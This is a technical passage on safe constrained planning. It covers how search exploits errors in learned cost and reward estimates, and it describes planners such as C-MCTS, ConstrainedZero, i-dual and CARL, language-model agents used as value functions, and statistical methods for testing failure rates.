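An estimate with no average error has the same problem when the planner ranks plans by it. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a planner for self-driving cars, give a short proof. Let $J(a)$ be the estimated value of plan $a$, $J^*(a)$ its true value and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the error. If $\hat a$ is the plan that looks best and $a^*$ the one that is best, then $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$, so

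$$e(\hat a) - e(a^*) \ge J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \ge 0.$$

The error at $a^*$ averages zero, so the planner overestimates its chosen plan, on average, by at least as much as it loses by choosing that plan over $a^*$.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overestimate from picking the highest-rated of $N$ equally good options when the estimation errors are normally distributed. It is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.5 for 10 options and 2.5 for 100. Similarly, a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk tends to underestimate that plan's risk. If the errors in its risk estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, the safest-looking of 100 equally risky plans seems about 0.05 safer than it is.

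Correlated errors change these figures. Suppose the 100 infeasible branches fall into ten groups of similar branches, and the branches in each group always pass or fail together. The probability that at least one passes is then 0.40, the same as for ten independent branches. If all 100 pass or fail together, the probability is only 0.05, but every branch passes when the check fails. The expected number of wrong passes is 5 in each case.

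A second check also helps less when its errors are correlated with those of the first. If the second check had the same error rate but erred independently, the chance of a wrong pass would fall to 0.0025 per branch, and the chance of at least one wrong pass in 100 branches would fall to 0.22. If both checks make the same mistakes, the chance of at least one wrong pass stays at 0.99. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies automatic checkers of generated answers, warns that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent.

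A large number of rejected branches is also a warning sign. Suppose a check passes every feasible branch and 5% of infeasible ones. If half of all branches are feasible, about 5% of those that pass are infeasible, but that share rises to 83% if only 1% of all branches are feasible. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematical problems, showing that an answer that passes an imperfect checker is more likely to be wrong if many earlier attempts failed.

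### A robot that stopped opening the drawer

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this kind of selection in simulated robots. Their planner samples 256 action sequences around a policy copied from demonstrations. A network trained on human comparisons of short clips scores each sequence, and a setting controls how strongly the planner favours the highest scores.

In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The network's scores matched 97% of the human comparisons held back from training. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, and the planner did so in all 20 runs when it favoured high scores only slightly. When it favoured them strongly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the true return was 76% below that of the copied policy. With a perfect scorer and the same strong setting, the planner did better than the copied policy, so errors in the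 learned scores caused the failure.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide because the planner scores different sequences from those in the data. Another drawer scorer had an accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. Measuring disagreement among several trained networks didn't solve the problem. The disagreement understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, since networks trained on the same labels share mistakes. Collecting new labels on the planner's own trajectories helped more.

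These experiments concern reward, where Bakshi and Bose note that an error shared by all candidates does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A shared error can do harm when plans must stay under a safety limit. A risk estimate that is 0.05 too low for every plan still ranks the plans correctly, but it lets through plans that are up to 0.05 over the limit.

### C-MCTS: a learned estimate that prunes

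Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, use a learned estimate of constraint cost to prune a Monte Carlo tree search. The estimate comes from a "safety critic", a group of neural networks that they train before the agent is deployed:

1. The planner runs in a detailed simulator and maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times constraint cost. Different values of $\lambda$ produce runs on both sides of the limit.
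2. Each network learns to predict the remaining cost after a given action. Its training target is the cost of that action plus its own prediction for the next state and action.
3. The designer tests the planner with the new critic and repeats the process if it breaks the limit.

During deployment, the planner uses a faster, less accurate simulator. When it reaches a new state after $t$ steps, it adds the cost so far to the critic's average prediction $\hat\mu$ for each action. It prunes the action if

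$$g_c + \gamma^t \hat\mu > L \quad \text{and} \quad \hat\sigma \le \sigma_{\max},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later costs, $\hat\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks and $\sigma_{\max}$ is a fixed cut-off.

Under the second condition, the planner ignores the networks' prediction and keeps the branch if they disagree too much. With a cut-off of 0.1, the planner ignored most of the critic's warnings, so the agent exceeded the limit. With 0.5, the agent stayed within the limit on average and had far fewer violations. Networks disagree most about situations missing from their training data, so the planner is least likely to prune where it has the least evidence. Pruning whenever the networks disagree would be safer, but it could leave the agent with no action to take.

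Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS on Rocksample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks with a limit on its use of a sensor. On three maps of increasing size, C-MCTS earned rewards of 13.93, 11.0 and 7.14 with 1,024 planning iterations. A version of CC-POMCP earned 13.72, 9.83 and 5.26 with about a million iterations. C-MCTS also had fewer violations in total, although its average cost was closer to the limit.

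In a second test, closer to physical safety, an agent had to cross a grid without entering unsafe squares, and wind in the top row pushed it down with a probability of 0.3. The fast simulator had no wind, while the detailed one used a probability of 0.25. C-MCTS, which used a learned cost estimate, avoided the windy row and had no violations in 100 episodes. The older planner calculated costs exactly but relied on the fast simulator, so it sometimes took the windy route, which led to violations.

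Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that their training will eventually produce a feasible planner. If the critic underestimates a cost, the planner tries the branch in the detailed simulator, and the result corrects the critic. This correction works only for situations the simulator reaches, and only if further training doesn't bring the error back. Overestimates are harder to correct, because the planner prunes those branches and collects no new data from them. The critic also learns the simulator's errors. When the training simulator made the rover's sensor look more reliable than it was, the agent violated the limit more often.

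### ConstrainedZero: a limit that adapts during the search

In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) limit the probability of failure when the agent doesn't know its exact state. A single neural network takes the agent's belief about its state and returns a promising action, an estimated value and an estimated probability of failure. They train the failure estimate on complete simulated episodes, labelling each belief by whether the agent failed from that point onwards.

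During the search, the planner combines the immediate risk $p$ of an action with the estimated later risk $p'$:

$$p + \delta\,(1-p)\,p'.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this is the execution-risk formula from RAO*. A smaller $\delta$ gives later failures less weight, which makes the estimate more optimistic. With $\delta = 0.95$, for example, a 10% risk ten steps ahead counts as about 6%. The planner averages these values over its simulated runs to get a failure estimate $F$ for each action.

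ConstrainedZero allows only actions with $F$ at or below a threshold, which it adjusts separately at each belief because a threshold fixed at the target $\Delta_0$ would sometimes rule out every action. Whenever the planner updates an action's $F$, it raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$ if $F$ is above the threshold and otherwise lowers it by $\eta\Delta_0$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. For a 1% target, one step up is as large as 99 steps down. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest $F$ at that belief, so at least one action is always available.

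The planner selects actions using the larger of this threshold and the original target, so adaptation can loosen the limit but never tighten it. If every action looks too dangerous, the agent still acts and can't refuse the task.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems. In LightDark, an agent must stop at a target while unsure of its position. In the second problem, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft, and in the third, an operator stores carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The target failure rate was 1% in the first two and 5% in the third. The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs, with the average return in brackets:

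| Planner | LightDark | Aircraft | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% (13.07) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Fixed threshold | 66% (27.47) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.86) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Failure estimate alone, one step ahead | 80% (0.05) | 0% (−1.62) | 0% (0.00) |

The fixed threshold led to many more failures than the adaptive one, even though it is never looser. Moss and colleagues say this is because a planner with a fixed threshold doesn't respond to the outcomes of its actions. The selection formula suggests a more specific reason. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action fails the risk test, so when every action fails, all the scores are zero and risk no longer affects the choice. With the adaptive threshold, the action that looks safest always passes. The two versions also trained separate networks,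 so the difference may have grown during training.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may miss its target when the estimates are approximate. One failure in 100 runs is also too little evidence to confirm a 1% failure rate.

### Later planners with learned risk

More recent planners are designed to allow for errors in the cost estimates. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier method for treating its cost estimates as exact. Its planner, SPOWL, adjusts the safety threshold to the current cost estimates for its policy's trajectories. As with ConstrainedZero, the threshold depends partly on the estimates it is supposed to control.

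*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents two planners that limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. One adds a safety margin to the cost estimate for errors in a learned model, and the margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often. OptPess-LP uses the same kind of pessimism. For a single limit, the formula behind the other planner's guarantee requires about 148,000 visits to every state in the tree to bring the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes within 0.1 of the limit with 95% confidence.

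Other work adds optimism deliberately. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of possible trade-offs between cost and reward for each branch. It normally estimates these by simulation but could also get them from a trained network. It adds a point with zero cost and zero reward to each new branch, to keep exploration "cost-optimistic" when the simulated run found no safe path. The planner uses the same sets to choose its real actions, so a zero that it hasn't yet replaced can make a dangerous action appear to be within the cost limit.

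Logs of competent driving contain few crashes. To give their driving planner data about failures, Qu and colleagues let partly trained driving programs crash in simulation and had an expert program label what the car should have done. Drivers often brake hard just before a collision, so a network trained on this data could wrongly learn that braking is dangerous. Qu and colleagues therefore penalised the network during training whenever harder braking raised the predicted risk.

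The planner subtracts 50 times the predicted collision risk from the value of each plan. If a collision is certain from the start, this penalty is roughly the whole value of a good plan. A 2% risk throughout the plan lowers its value by 1 unit. Because the planner has no hard limit on risk, it will accept that 2% risk for any gain larger than 1 unit.

Learning a more accurate physics model doesn't remove every source of optimism. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that planning can fail even when the model predicts physical consequences accurately, if the designer left out an objective or set a cost too low.

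### Language models as value functions

A language-model agent carries out tasks by choosing actions such as clicking a link or running a program. Without an explicit search, it usually commits to one line of reasoning. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) compares this to a greedy search guided by an unknown heuristic inside the model. Testing whether such a heuristic is admissible requires first getting the model to output its estimates.

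Koh and colleagues made the search explicit in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024). In their web agent, a language model proposes several actions from the current page, and a model is prompted separately to score each resulting page using the task instruction and screenshots. The agent expands the highest-scoring page first. The user sets the depth, the number of actions per page, the search budget and the score at which the search stops.

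The method is loosely based on A*, but its score predicts success rather than bounding the remaining cost. A search that stops at the first high enough score is also prone to stopping at a score that is wrong. Koh and colleagues found that larger search trees improved results, but in mathematics, more search has sometimes been worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared searches guided by a learned checker with generating a larger number of complete answers. Guided search was ahead at first, but in one comparison it fell behind at four samples and was about 20% behind at 32.

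### Trying a branch on a live website

WebSynthesis searches predicted pages, but an agent searching a live site has to carry out every action it explores, so the risk grows with the size of the search. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of doing something the agent can't undo. A plan of 5 actions then has about a 5% chance of causing such a mistake. If the agent tries 40 actions on the live site before settling on a plan, the chance is about 33%, even if the final plan is harmless. Searching a predicted site exposes the user only to the 5 actions the agent finally carries out. But the agent chose those actions because their predicted outcomes looked good, so it is more likely than average that the model predicted their outcomes wrongly.

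Returning to an earlier page can fail too. The browser's back button may restore the page without emptying the basket or cancelling a sent message. If the agent instead gets there by repeating its actions from the start, it may add the same item to the basket again.

A safer design would allow only reversible actions during a live search and postpone the others until the agent has chosen a plan. The agent could predict the result of pressing "confirm order" without pressing the button. This resembles SafeRTS, which moved only to states with a known way to safety. The agent still needs a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions. If a language model makes that judgement and is wrong 5% of the time, it will misjudge some actions during a large search.

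### Constraints-of-Thought: checking actions during the search

A language model can also translate the user's instructions into explicit rules. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a written strategy into pairs of an intention and a rule that a program can check. In the board game Risk, the intention might be to strengthen a border and the rule to place five troops on a certain territory. The planner checks each proposed action against the rule before adding it to the search tree. If none satisfies the rule, the planner falls back on any legal action. A final check removes actions that the rules don't support.

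Alrashedy and colleagues compared this with applying the rules only after the search, using GPT-4.1 on 100 game positions. The score was 0.75 with checks during the search and 0.86 with checks afterwards, and the average time fell from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. They don't name the score in that passage, but they call the lower number an improvement. This is consistent with the Earth Mover's Distance, which they use for Risk elsewhere and which is lower when the planner's troop placement is closer to a human reference. Their main results give 0.51 for the same method and model, and they don't explain the difference in the main text.

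The score measures agreement with the human's strategy, not danger or the number of broken rules. The comparison supports early checking as a way to save time and stay close to instructions, but it provides no evidence about a safety limit.

The rules can also be wrong. When Alrashedy and colleagues deliberately put wrong troop numbers into up to 30% of the rules, performance fell gradually. They also found that overly strict rules removed good actions, much as an overestimate prunes a feasible plan. For some other tasks, a language model does the final check, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the planner.

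A yes-or-no rule for single actions can't replace an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose an agent may spend £100 in total. Three £40 purchases would each pass a rule that no purchase may exceed £100, but together they cost £120. To stay within the budget, the agent has to add up what it has spent and estimate what the rest of the task will cost.

Neither Koh and colleagues' value function nor the rules in Constraints-of-Thought estimate a constraint cost, so their results don't show how often language-model agents underestimate one, or by how much. The evidence that search exploits low cost estimates comes from the other planners in this section, and language-model agents may not exploit them at the same rate.

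### Heuristics that a language model writes as code

A language model can write a program that computes the heuristic instead of scoring every state itself. The planner can run the program thousands of times without calling the model again. The designer can also read the program, which makes it possible to prove that the heuristic is admissible. Such a proof is rarely practical for a neural network.

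A language model can write a damage estimate that is admissible or one that isn't. For the delivery robot, multiplying the remaining distance by the average damage per metre gives an estimate that is too high on smooth floors, so it isn't admissible. If the program instead uses the shortest possible distance and the least damage per metre on any surface, its estimate can never exceed the true damage. But that estimate is less accurate on most routes, so a model asked for a fast search may well use the average instead.

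Tests on sample problems can show that a heuristic overestimates, but passing them doesn't prove that it never will. Without a proof, the planner can use the heuristic to decide which branches to expand first, as in focal search, and prune with a simpler bound known to be admissible.

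## Testing a planner against its limits

Researchers usually test a constrained planner by counting the problems it solves before a cutoff and measuring how long it takes. These results show whether better estimates save work, but they provide much less information about safety.

Trevizan and colleagues tested i-dual, the planner that builds its policy from a growing linear program, on three kinds of problem:

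- **Search and rescue:** A vehicle must find a survivor on a grid and bring her to safety as fast as possible, with a limit on expected fuel use. It knows where one survivor is, and there may be others.
- **Elevators:** The planner moves elevators in a 20-floor building as little as possible. Each passenger's expected waiting and travel times have a limit of 30, except for one VIP, whose limits are 15 and 21.
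- **Exploding blocks:** The planner rearranges blocks that may explode when it puts them down. The limit on the expected number of explosions is the lowest two-decimal value that any policy can meet.

Each planner had 30 minutes of processor time and 4 GB of memory per problem. The baseline was a single linear program over every reachable state.

In one search-and-rescue setting, the full linear program covered 102,928 states on average, while i-dual with admissible estimates explored 4,129. Solution time fell by a much smaller factor, from 623 seconds to 220, because i-dual has to solve a new linear program each time it adds states. On harder problems on the same 4-by-4 grid, where three quarters of the locations might hold another survivor, i-dual solved 97 of the 120 problems and the full program solved none.

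### Changing only the constraint estimate

Those comparisons change the algorithm and the estimates together, but the elevator tests include pairs of runs that differ only in the constraint estimate. The table shows the setting with two elevators, one expected call and two known calls, and then the total over all 24 elevator settings.

| Objective estimate | Constraint estimate | Solved, of 30 | Average time (s) | Average states | Solved in all settings, of 720 |
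|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-cut | h-max | 13 | 682 | 9,240 | 234 |
| LM-cut | Zero | 16 | 754 | 10,748 | 234 |
| Additive | Zero | 30 | 19 | 1,034 | 588 |
| Additive | Additive | 30 | 9 | 957 | 595 |
| Full linear program | None | 30 | 375 | 117,819 | 335 |

LM-cut and h-max are both admissible. The h-max estimate is the cost of the most expensive single subgoal, so it is more informative than an estimate of zero. In this setting, h-max reduced the number of states by 14%, but i-dual solved three fewer problems with it.

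The time spent computing estimates probably isn't the cause here. When i-dual used h-max for every cost, the estimates took only 2.3% of its time. The slow part was LM-cut, which both versions used for the objective. In a smaller setting with one elevator, h-max took 47% of the time, so computing time could be the cause in other settings.

Chance could easily explain the difference. Suppose both versions attempted the same 30 problems, and the version with the zero estimate solved everything the other did plus three more. If each of those three was equally likely to favour either version, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The state counts are also hard to compare. If they cover only solved problems, as the times do, the lower figure is an average over 13 problems and the higher one over 16, and the three extra problems may have raised the average because they were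 larger.

With h-max, a better admissible estimate for the constraints, i-dual solved seven more one-elevator problems and seven fewer two-elevator problems. It solved 234 problems overall, the same number as without h-max.

### What the additive estimate may lose

The additive estimate adds up the costs of the subgoals as if the agent had to achieve each one separately. If a robot has to collect two parcels from the same room and the trip does 2 units of damage, the additive estimate counts the trip twice and gives 4. If the damage limit has 3 units left, the planner would prune a feasible plan. The h-max estimate counts the trip once.

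With the additive estimate for both costs, i-dual solved all 30 problems in the setting above, but its policies may not have been optimal. Trevizan and colleagues' results tables don't include policy costs, so the size of any loss in quality is unknown.

The table suggests that users can get most of the speed without the risk of pruning feasible plans. With the constraint estimate fixed at zero, which is always admissible, replacing LM-cut with the additive estimate for the objective raised the total from 234 to 588. Using the additive estimate for the constraints as well added only seven more.

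The exploding-blocks problems are a harder test of overestimates because each limit is within 0.01 of the lowest feasible value. Even so, i-dual found policies for the same eight of the nine problems whether it used additive or admissible estimates. When Trevizan and colleagues extended the cutoff to two hours, i-dual solved the ninth with additive estimates but not with LM-cut. Overestimates didn't stop i-dual from finding a policy in any of these problems, but nine problems are too few to show how often they would do so elsewhere.

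### Estimates that account for the limits

In their 2017 paper on occupation measures, Trevizan and colleagues used the same planner to compare estimates that account for the limits with estimates that don't. One of these estimates, ROC, counts an action's outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In the elevator tests, a constraint estimate helped little, perhaps because it treated each cost separately.

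In search and rescue, adding the limits to ROC didn't change the number of problems solved in any of the eight settings in the paper's main table. In a second domain, a printer with unreliable parts had to print several sheets without exceeding a limit on the expected number of paper jams. There, i-dual solved 16 problems in all 30 runs with the limit-aware version of ROC and in none with the ordinary version.

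The comparison changes the objective and constraint estimates at the same time, so it doesn't show which one helped. It does show that taking the limits into account can help a planner greatly on one kind of problem and hardly at all on another, so a benchmark with only one domain could have suggested either result.

### CARL's results by domain

Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL, which turns limits into adjustable penalties, on 43 problem settings with 30 runs each. CARL succeeded in 1,264 of the 1,290 runs, compared with 808 for the best earlier method. The cutoff for each run was again 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table shows CARL's results with ROC, which CARL recalculated for each set of penalty weights.

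| Domain | Limited costs | Solved by CARL with ROC | How the planners compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | Fuel | 180 of 180 | CARL was best, with either ROC or LM-cut |
| Elevators | Waiting and travel times | 184 of 210 | i-dual was better with one elevator, CARL with two |
| Exploding blocks | Destroyed blocks | 270 of 270 | CARL was usually fastest with LM-cut |
| Printer | Failed parts, use of one part | 360 of 360 | i²-dual was faster under tight failure limits |
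| Triangle Tireworld | Spending in several currencies | 270 of 270 | CARL was fastest with ROC |

In 2016, i-dual couldn't solve one of the exploding-blocks problems within 30 minutes. CARL solved it in all 30 runs and took 92 seconds on average with LM-cut.

All 26 of CARL's failures with ROC were in the elevator domain. In some, the method that changes one penalty weight at a time got stuck, and the slower fallback method ran out of time. In others, the subproblems were too hard.

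The printer results depend heavily on how tight the limit is. With at most 0.2 expected part failures and a limit on the use of one part, i²-dual took 65 seconds on average and CARL with ROC took 601. When the failure limit was 0.4, i²-dual solved only 3 of 30 runs, while CARL solved them all. At 0.6 and above, i²-dual solved none. A benchmark with only tight or only loose limits would therefore have favoured one of the planners.

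The limits in Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre on any road, barely test a planner's constraint estimates. Schmalz and Trevizan report that the best penalty weights are zero in almost all of these problems, which means the limits almost never raise the minimum expected cost. Tireworld accounts for 270 of the 1,290 instances, so about a fifth of the benchmark mainly measures a planner's speed when the limits hardly matter.

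The paper's appendix also compares estimates within CARL. The planner can recalculate ROC for each new set of weights, or use a less accurate version that stays valid for all weights. On the hardest search-and-rescue problems, recalculating cut the average time from 270 seconds to 127. On the printer problem with a failure limit of 0.2, recalculating raised the time from 235 seconds to 601. Both versions solved every run in these settings, so these differences come from the trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

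CARL can also use the limit-aware version of ROC, but that estimate isn't admissible for CARL's weighted subproblems. When the printer problem allowed no failures and limited the use of one part, this version cut the average time from 311 seconds to 1.5. When the failure limit was 0.2, CARL finished only 13 of 30 runs with this estimate. Schmalz and Trevizan found that CARL's solution was optimal whenever it finished with this estimate, though this isn't guaranteed.

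### Shortest paths with a weight limit

Planners for paths with a single weight limit have improved even faster. Ahmadi and colleagues compare results on the same large, realistic problems that Pulse often failed to solve within two days. A method called CSP solved 96% of them, and a later method, RC-BDA*, solved 99% within five hours. WC-EBBA*, which searches from both ends, was the first to solve them all, taking at most nine minutes on each.

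WC-BA*, the algorithm in "Weight constrained path finding with bidirectional A*", raises its lower bounds as it searches. On 2,000 new problems, it was up to 60% faster than WC-EBBA* and used up to 35% less memory. The tighter bounds may account for only a small part of the speedup, because WC-BA* also runs its two searches in parallel and no longer has to join partial paths from each side.

The same difficulty affects the newest results. For problems with several limits, Ahmadi and colleagues report speed-ups of more than two orders of magnitude from a method that improves the initial bounds, the dominance tests and the way it joins partial paths. In their work on WC-A*, Ahmadi and colleagues found that storing the frontier in queues that group plans by estimated cost was far faster than using a standard heap on difficult problems. A planner with worse estimates but a better queue could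 therefore win a comparison based on time.

*An Efficient Algorithm for the Quickest Path Reliability Problem* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the bounds. Its algorithm searches for ways to send data through a network within limits on time and budget. One variant calculates lower bounds on the remaining time and cost using the full network. The other first filters the network by capacity, which makes the bounds tighter. In the paper's worked example, one branch meets the limits under the looser bounds but not under the tighter ones. Both variants still find every solution, so the tighter bounds remove only branches that contain no solution.

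### What these benchmarks leave out

None of these results measures how often an optimistic estimate leads a planner into unsafe branches. A count of expanded states includes both useful states and states with no feasible completion. An estimate might halve that count and still leave most of the remaining expansions in unsafe branches.

The tests also don't measure the risk of stopping early, because when a planner reaches the cutoff, the researchers record the problem as unsolved and don't examine the unfinished policy. In the elevator setting above, i-dual with LM-cut and a zero constraint estimate ran out of time or memory on 14 of 30 problems. In a real building, the elevators would still have needed a policy, and the unfinished one might have met every passenger's limit or left the VIP waiting far too long. The planner's reported risk isn't enough to determine which, as the small example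 of an interrupted RAO* showed.

When a planner finishes, the tests count a feasible policy as a success but don't measure how many individual runs exceed the limit. The tests also assume the planner's model is correct, so they can't detect a policy that is safe only in the model.

Finally, the tests seldom check whether a planner can detect an impossible task. When Trevizan and colleagues proved a search-and-rescue or elevator problem infeasible, they replaced it with a new one. This makes sense in a test of speed, but a test of safety should include infeasible problems, because a planner that has to return something might return a policy that breaks the limit.

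### A test that records each failure separately

A better test would keep the planner, the objective estimate, the problems and the random seeds the same, and change only the constraint estimate. It would record the following:

1. **Wasted expansions:** how many states the planner expands that have no feasible completion.
2. **Lost solutions:** how often it reports that no plan exists when one does.
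3. **Violations after an early stop:** the true constraint cost of the answer available at each stopping time, compared with the cost that the planner reports.
4. **Violations in execution:** how often and by how much the agent exceeds the limit when it carries out the answer.

To measure wasted expansions, the tester needs the exact least constraint cost $h_c^*(n)$ from every state. When each action has one known result, a backward search gives this value, and an expansion is wasted if $g_c(n) + h_c^*(n) > L$. When outcomes are uncertain, the tester should check each intermediate policy instead of single states. Let $K$ be the expected constraint cost of its explored part and $q_n$ the probability that it reaches frontier state $n$. No completion of the policy can be feasible if

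$$K + \sum_n q_n\,h_c^*(n) > L.$$

Calculating these exact values is slow, but the tester can do it before the timed runs. This is practical for problems the size of the search-and-rescue example, which the full linear program solved in about ten minutes.

The tester can also vary the estimate by storing the exact values in a table and multiplying them all by a factor $\alpha$ before giving them to the planner. A factor of 0 gives the zero estimate, 1 gives the exact one, and anything above 1 gives an overestimate. Looking up a value takes the same time whatever the factor, so any difference in the results comes from accuracy alone. The tester can then run the planner with the real estimates and include the time they take to compute.

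Routes A and B from the pruning examples show what the test would find. The hazard limit is 3. Each route has a hazard of 1 on entry, with 4 remaining on A and 1 on B, and A looks quicker. In the last column, the agent has to move as soon as the planner has expanded the start, and it takes the quickest-looking route the planner has kept.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Estimated total hazard, A | Estimated total hazard, B | Result of the full search | Result if the agent must move at once |
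|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Returns B after expanding A | Takes A, true hazard 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Returns B after expanding A | Takes A, true hazard 5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.75 | Returns B, prunes A | Takes B, true hazard 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Returns B, prunes A | Takes B, true hazard 2 |
| 2.5 | 11 | 3.5 | Reports that no plan exists | Has no route to take |

On a standard benchmark, the first four rows would all count as solved, with only a small difference in time. The last column shows that the same estimates can determine whether the agent breaks the limit.

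The tester should therefore stop each search at several points, for instance after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expansions. Counting expansions makes the results repeatable on different computers, though a test for a real robot also needs time limits in seconds. The tester must also decide in advance what the agent does when it reaches an unexplored state, because otherwise an unfinished policy has no definite true cost. The agent could search again for the same number of expansions or follow a fallback plan.

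A planner often has no good way to put an upper bound on the true cost of its plan. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, note that finding an efficient upper bound for planning problems in general remains an open question. On test problems small enough to solve exactly, the tester can calculate the true cost and see how misleading the planner's reported cost was.

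To check for violations during execution, the tester should run the policy in a separate simulator, then repeat the test with probabilities that differ somewhat from those in the planner's model. The results should include the average cost, the share of runs over the limit and the worst run. The tester should also publish the result for each problem so that readers can check whether two versions failed on the same ones, which they can't do from the elevator tests' totals of 16 and 13 alone.

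### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs, the result is just under 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

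| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the tester needs more runs, 473 in total, to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If the tester fixes the planner after a failure, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different planner.

Repeating a few problems many times tests a planner less thoroughly than running it on many different problems. In CARL's exploding-blocks tests, 270 runs covered only nine problems, each with 30 random seeds. If all 270 runs were independent draws from the problems a user might face, having no failures would put the failure rate below 1.1%. If the seeds make little difference, there are effectively only nine draws, and the upper limit is 28%.

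Testing many versions of a planner can make one look safer than it is. Six cost estimates and five stopping times make 30 combinations. If each one truly fails on 1% of runs and the tester gives each its own 300 runs, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will have no failures. A tester who picks that combination should test it again on new problems before claiming a failure rate below 1%.

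SafeRTS, a real-time planner that moves only to states with a known way to safety, never failed when Cserna and colleagues tested it on 100 random traffic grids. Even this good result shows only that, for any one amount of planning time, its failure rate on such grids is below about 3%. Running the same grids with other amounts of planning time gives useful comparisons but doesn't enlarge the sample of grids.

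A failure rate of 3% would be far too high for most real uses. At that rate, a robot that crossed traffic ten times a day would have a collision about every three days. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but it would take about 3,000 grids without a failure to show that it is below 0.1%. A hundred grids are therefore too few to show that SafeRTS is safe enough to use. The experiment does show that SafeRTS is safer than LSS-LRTA*, which failed on a significant share of the same problems.
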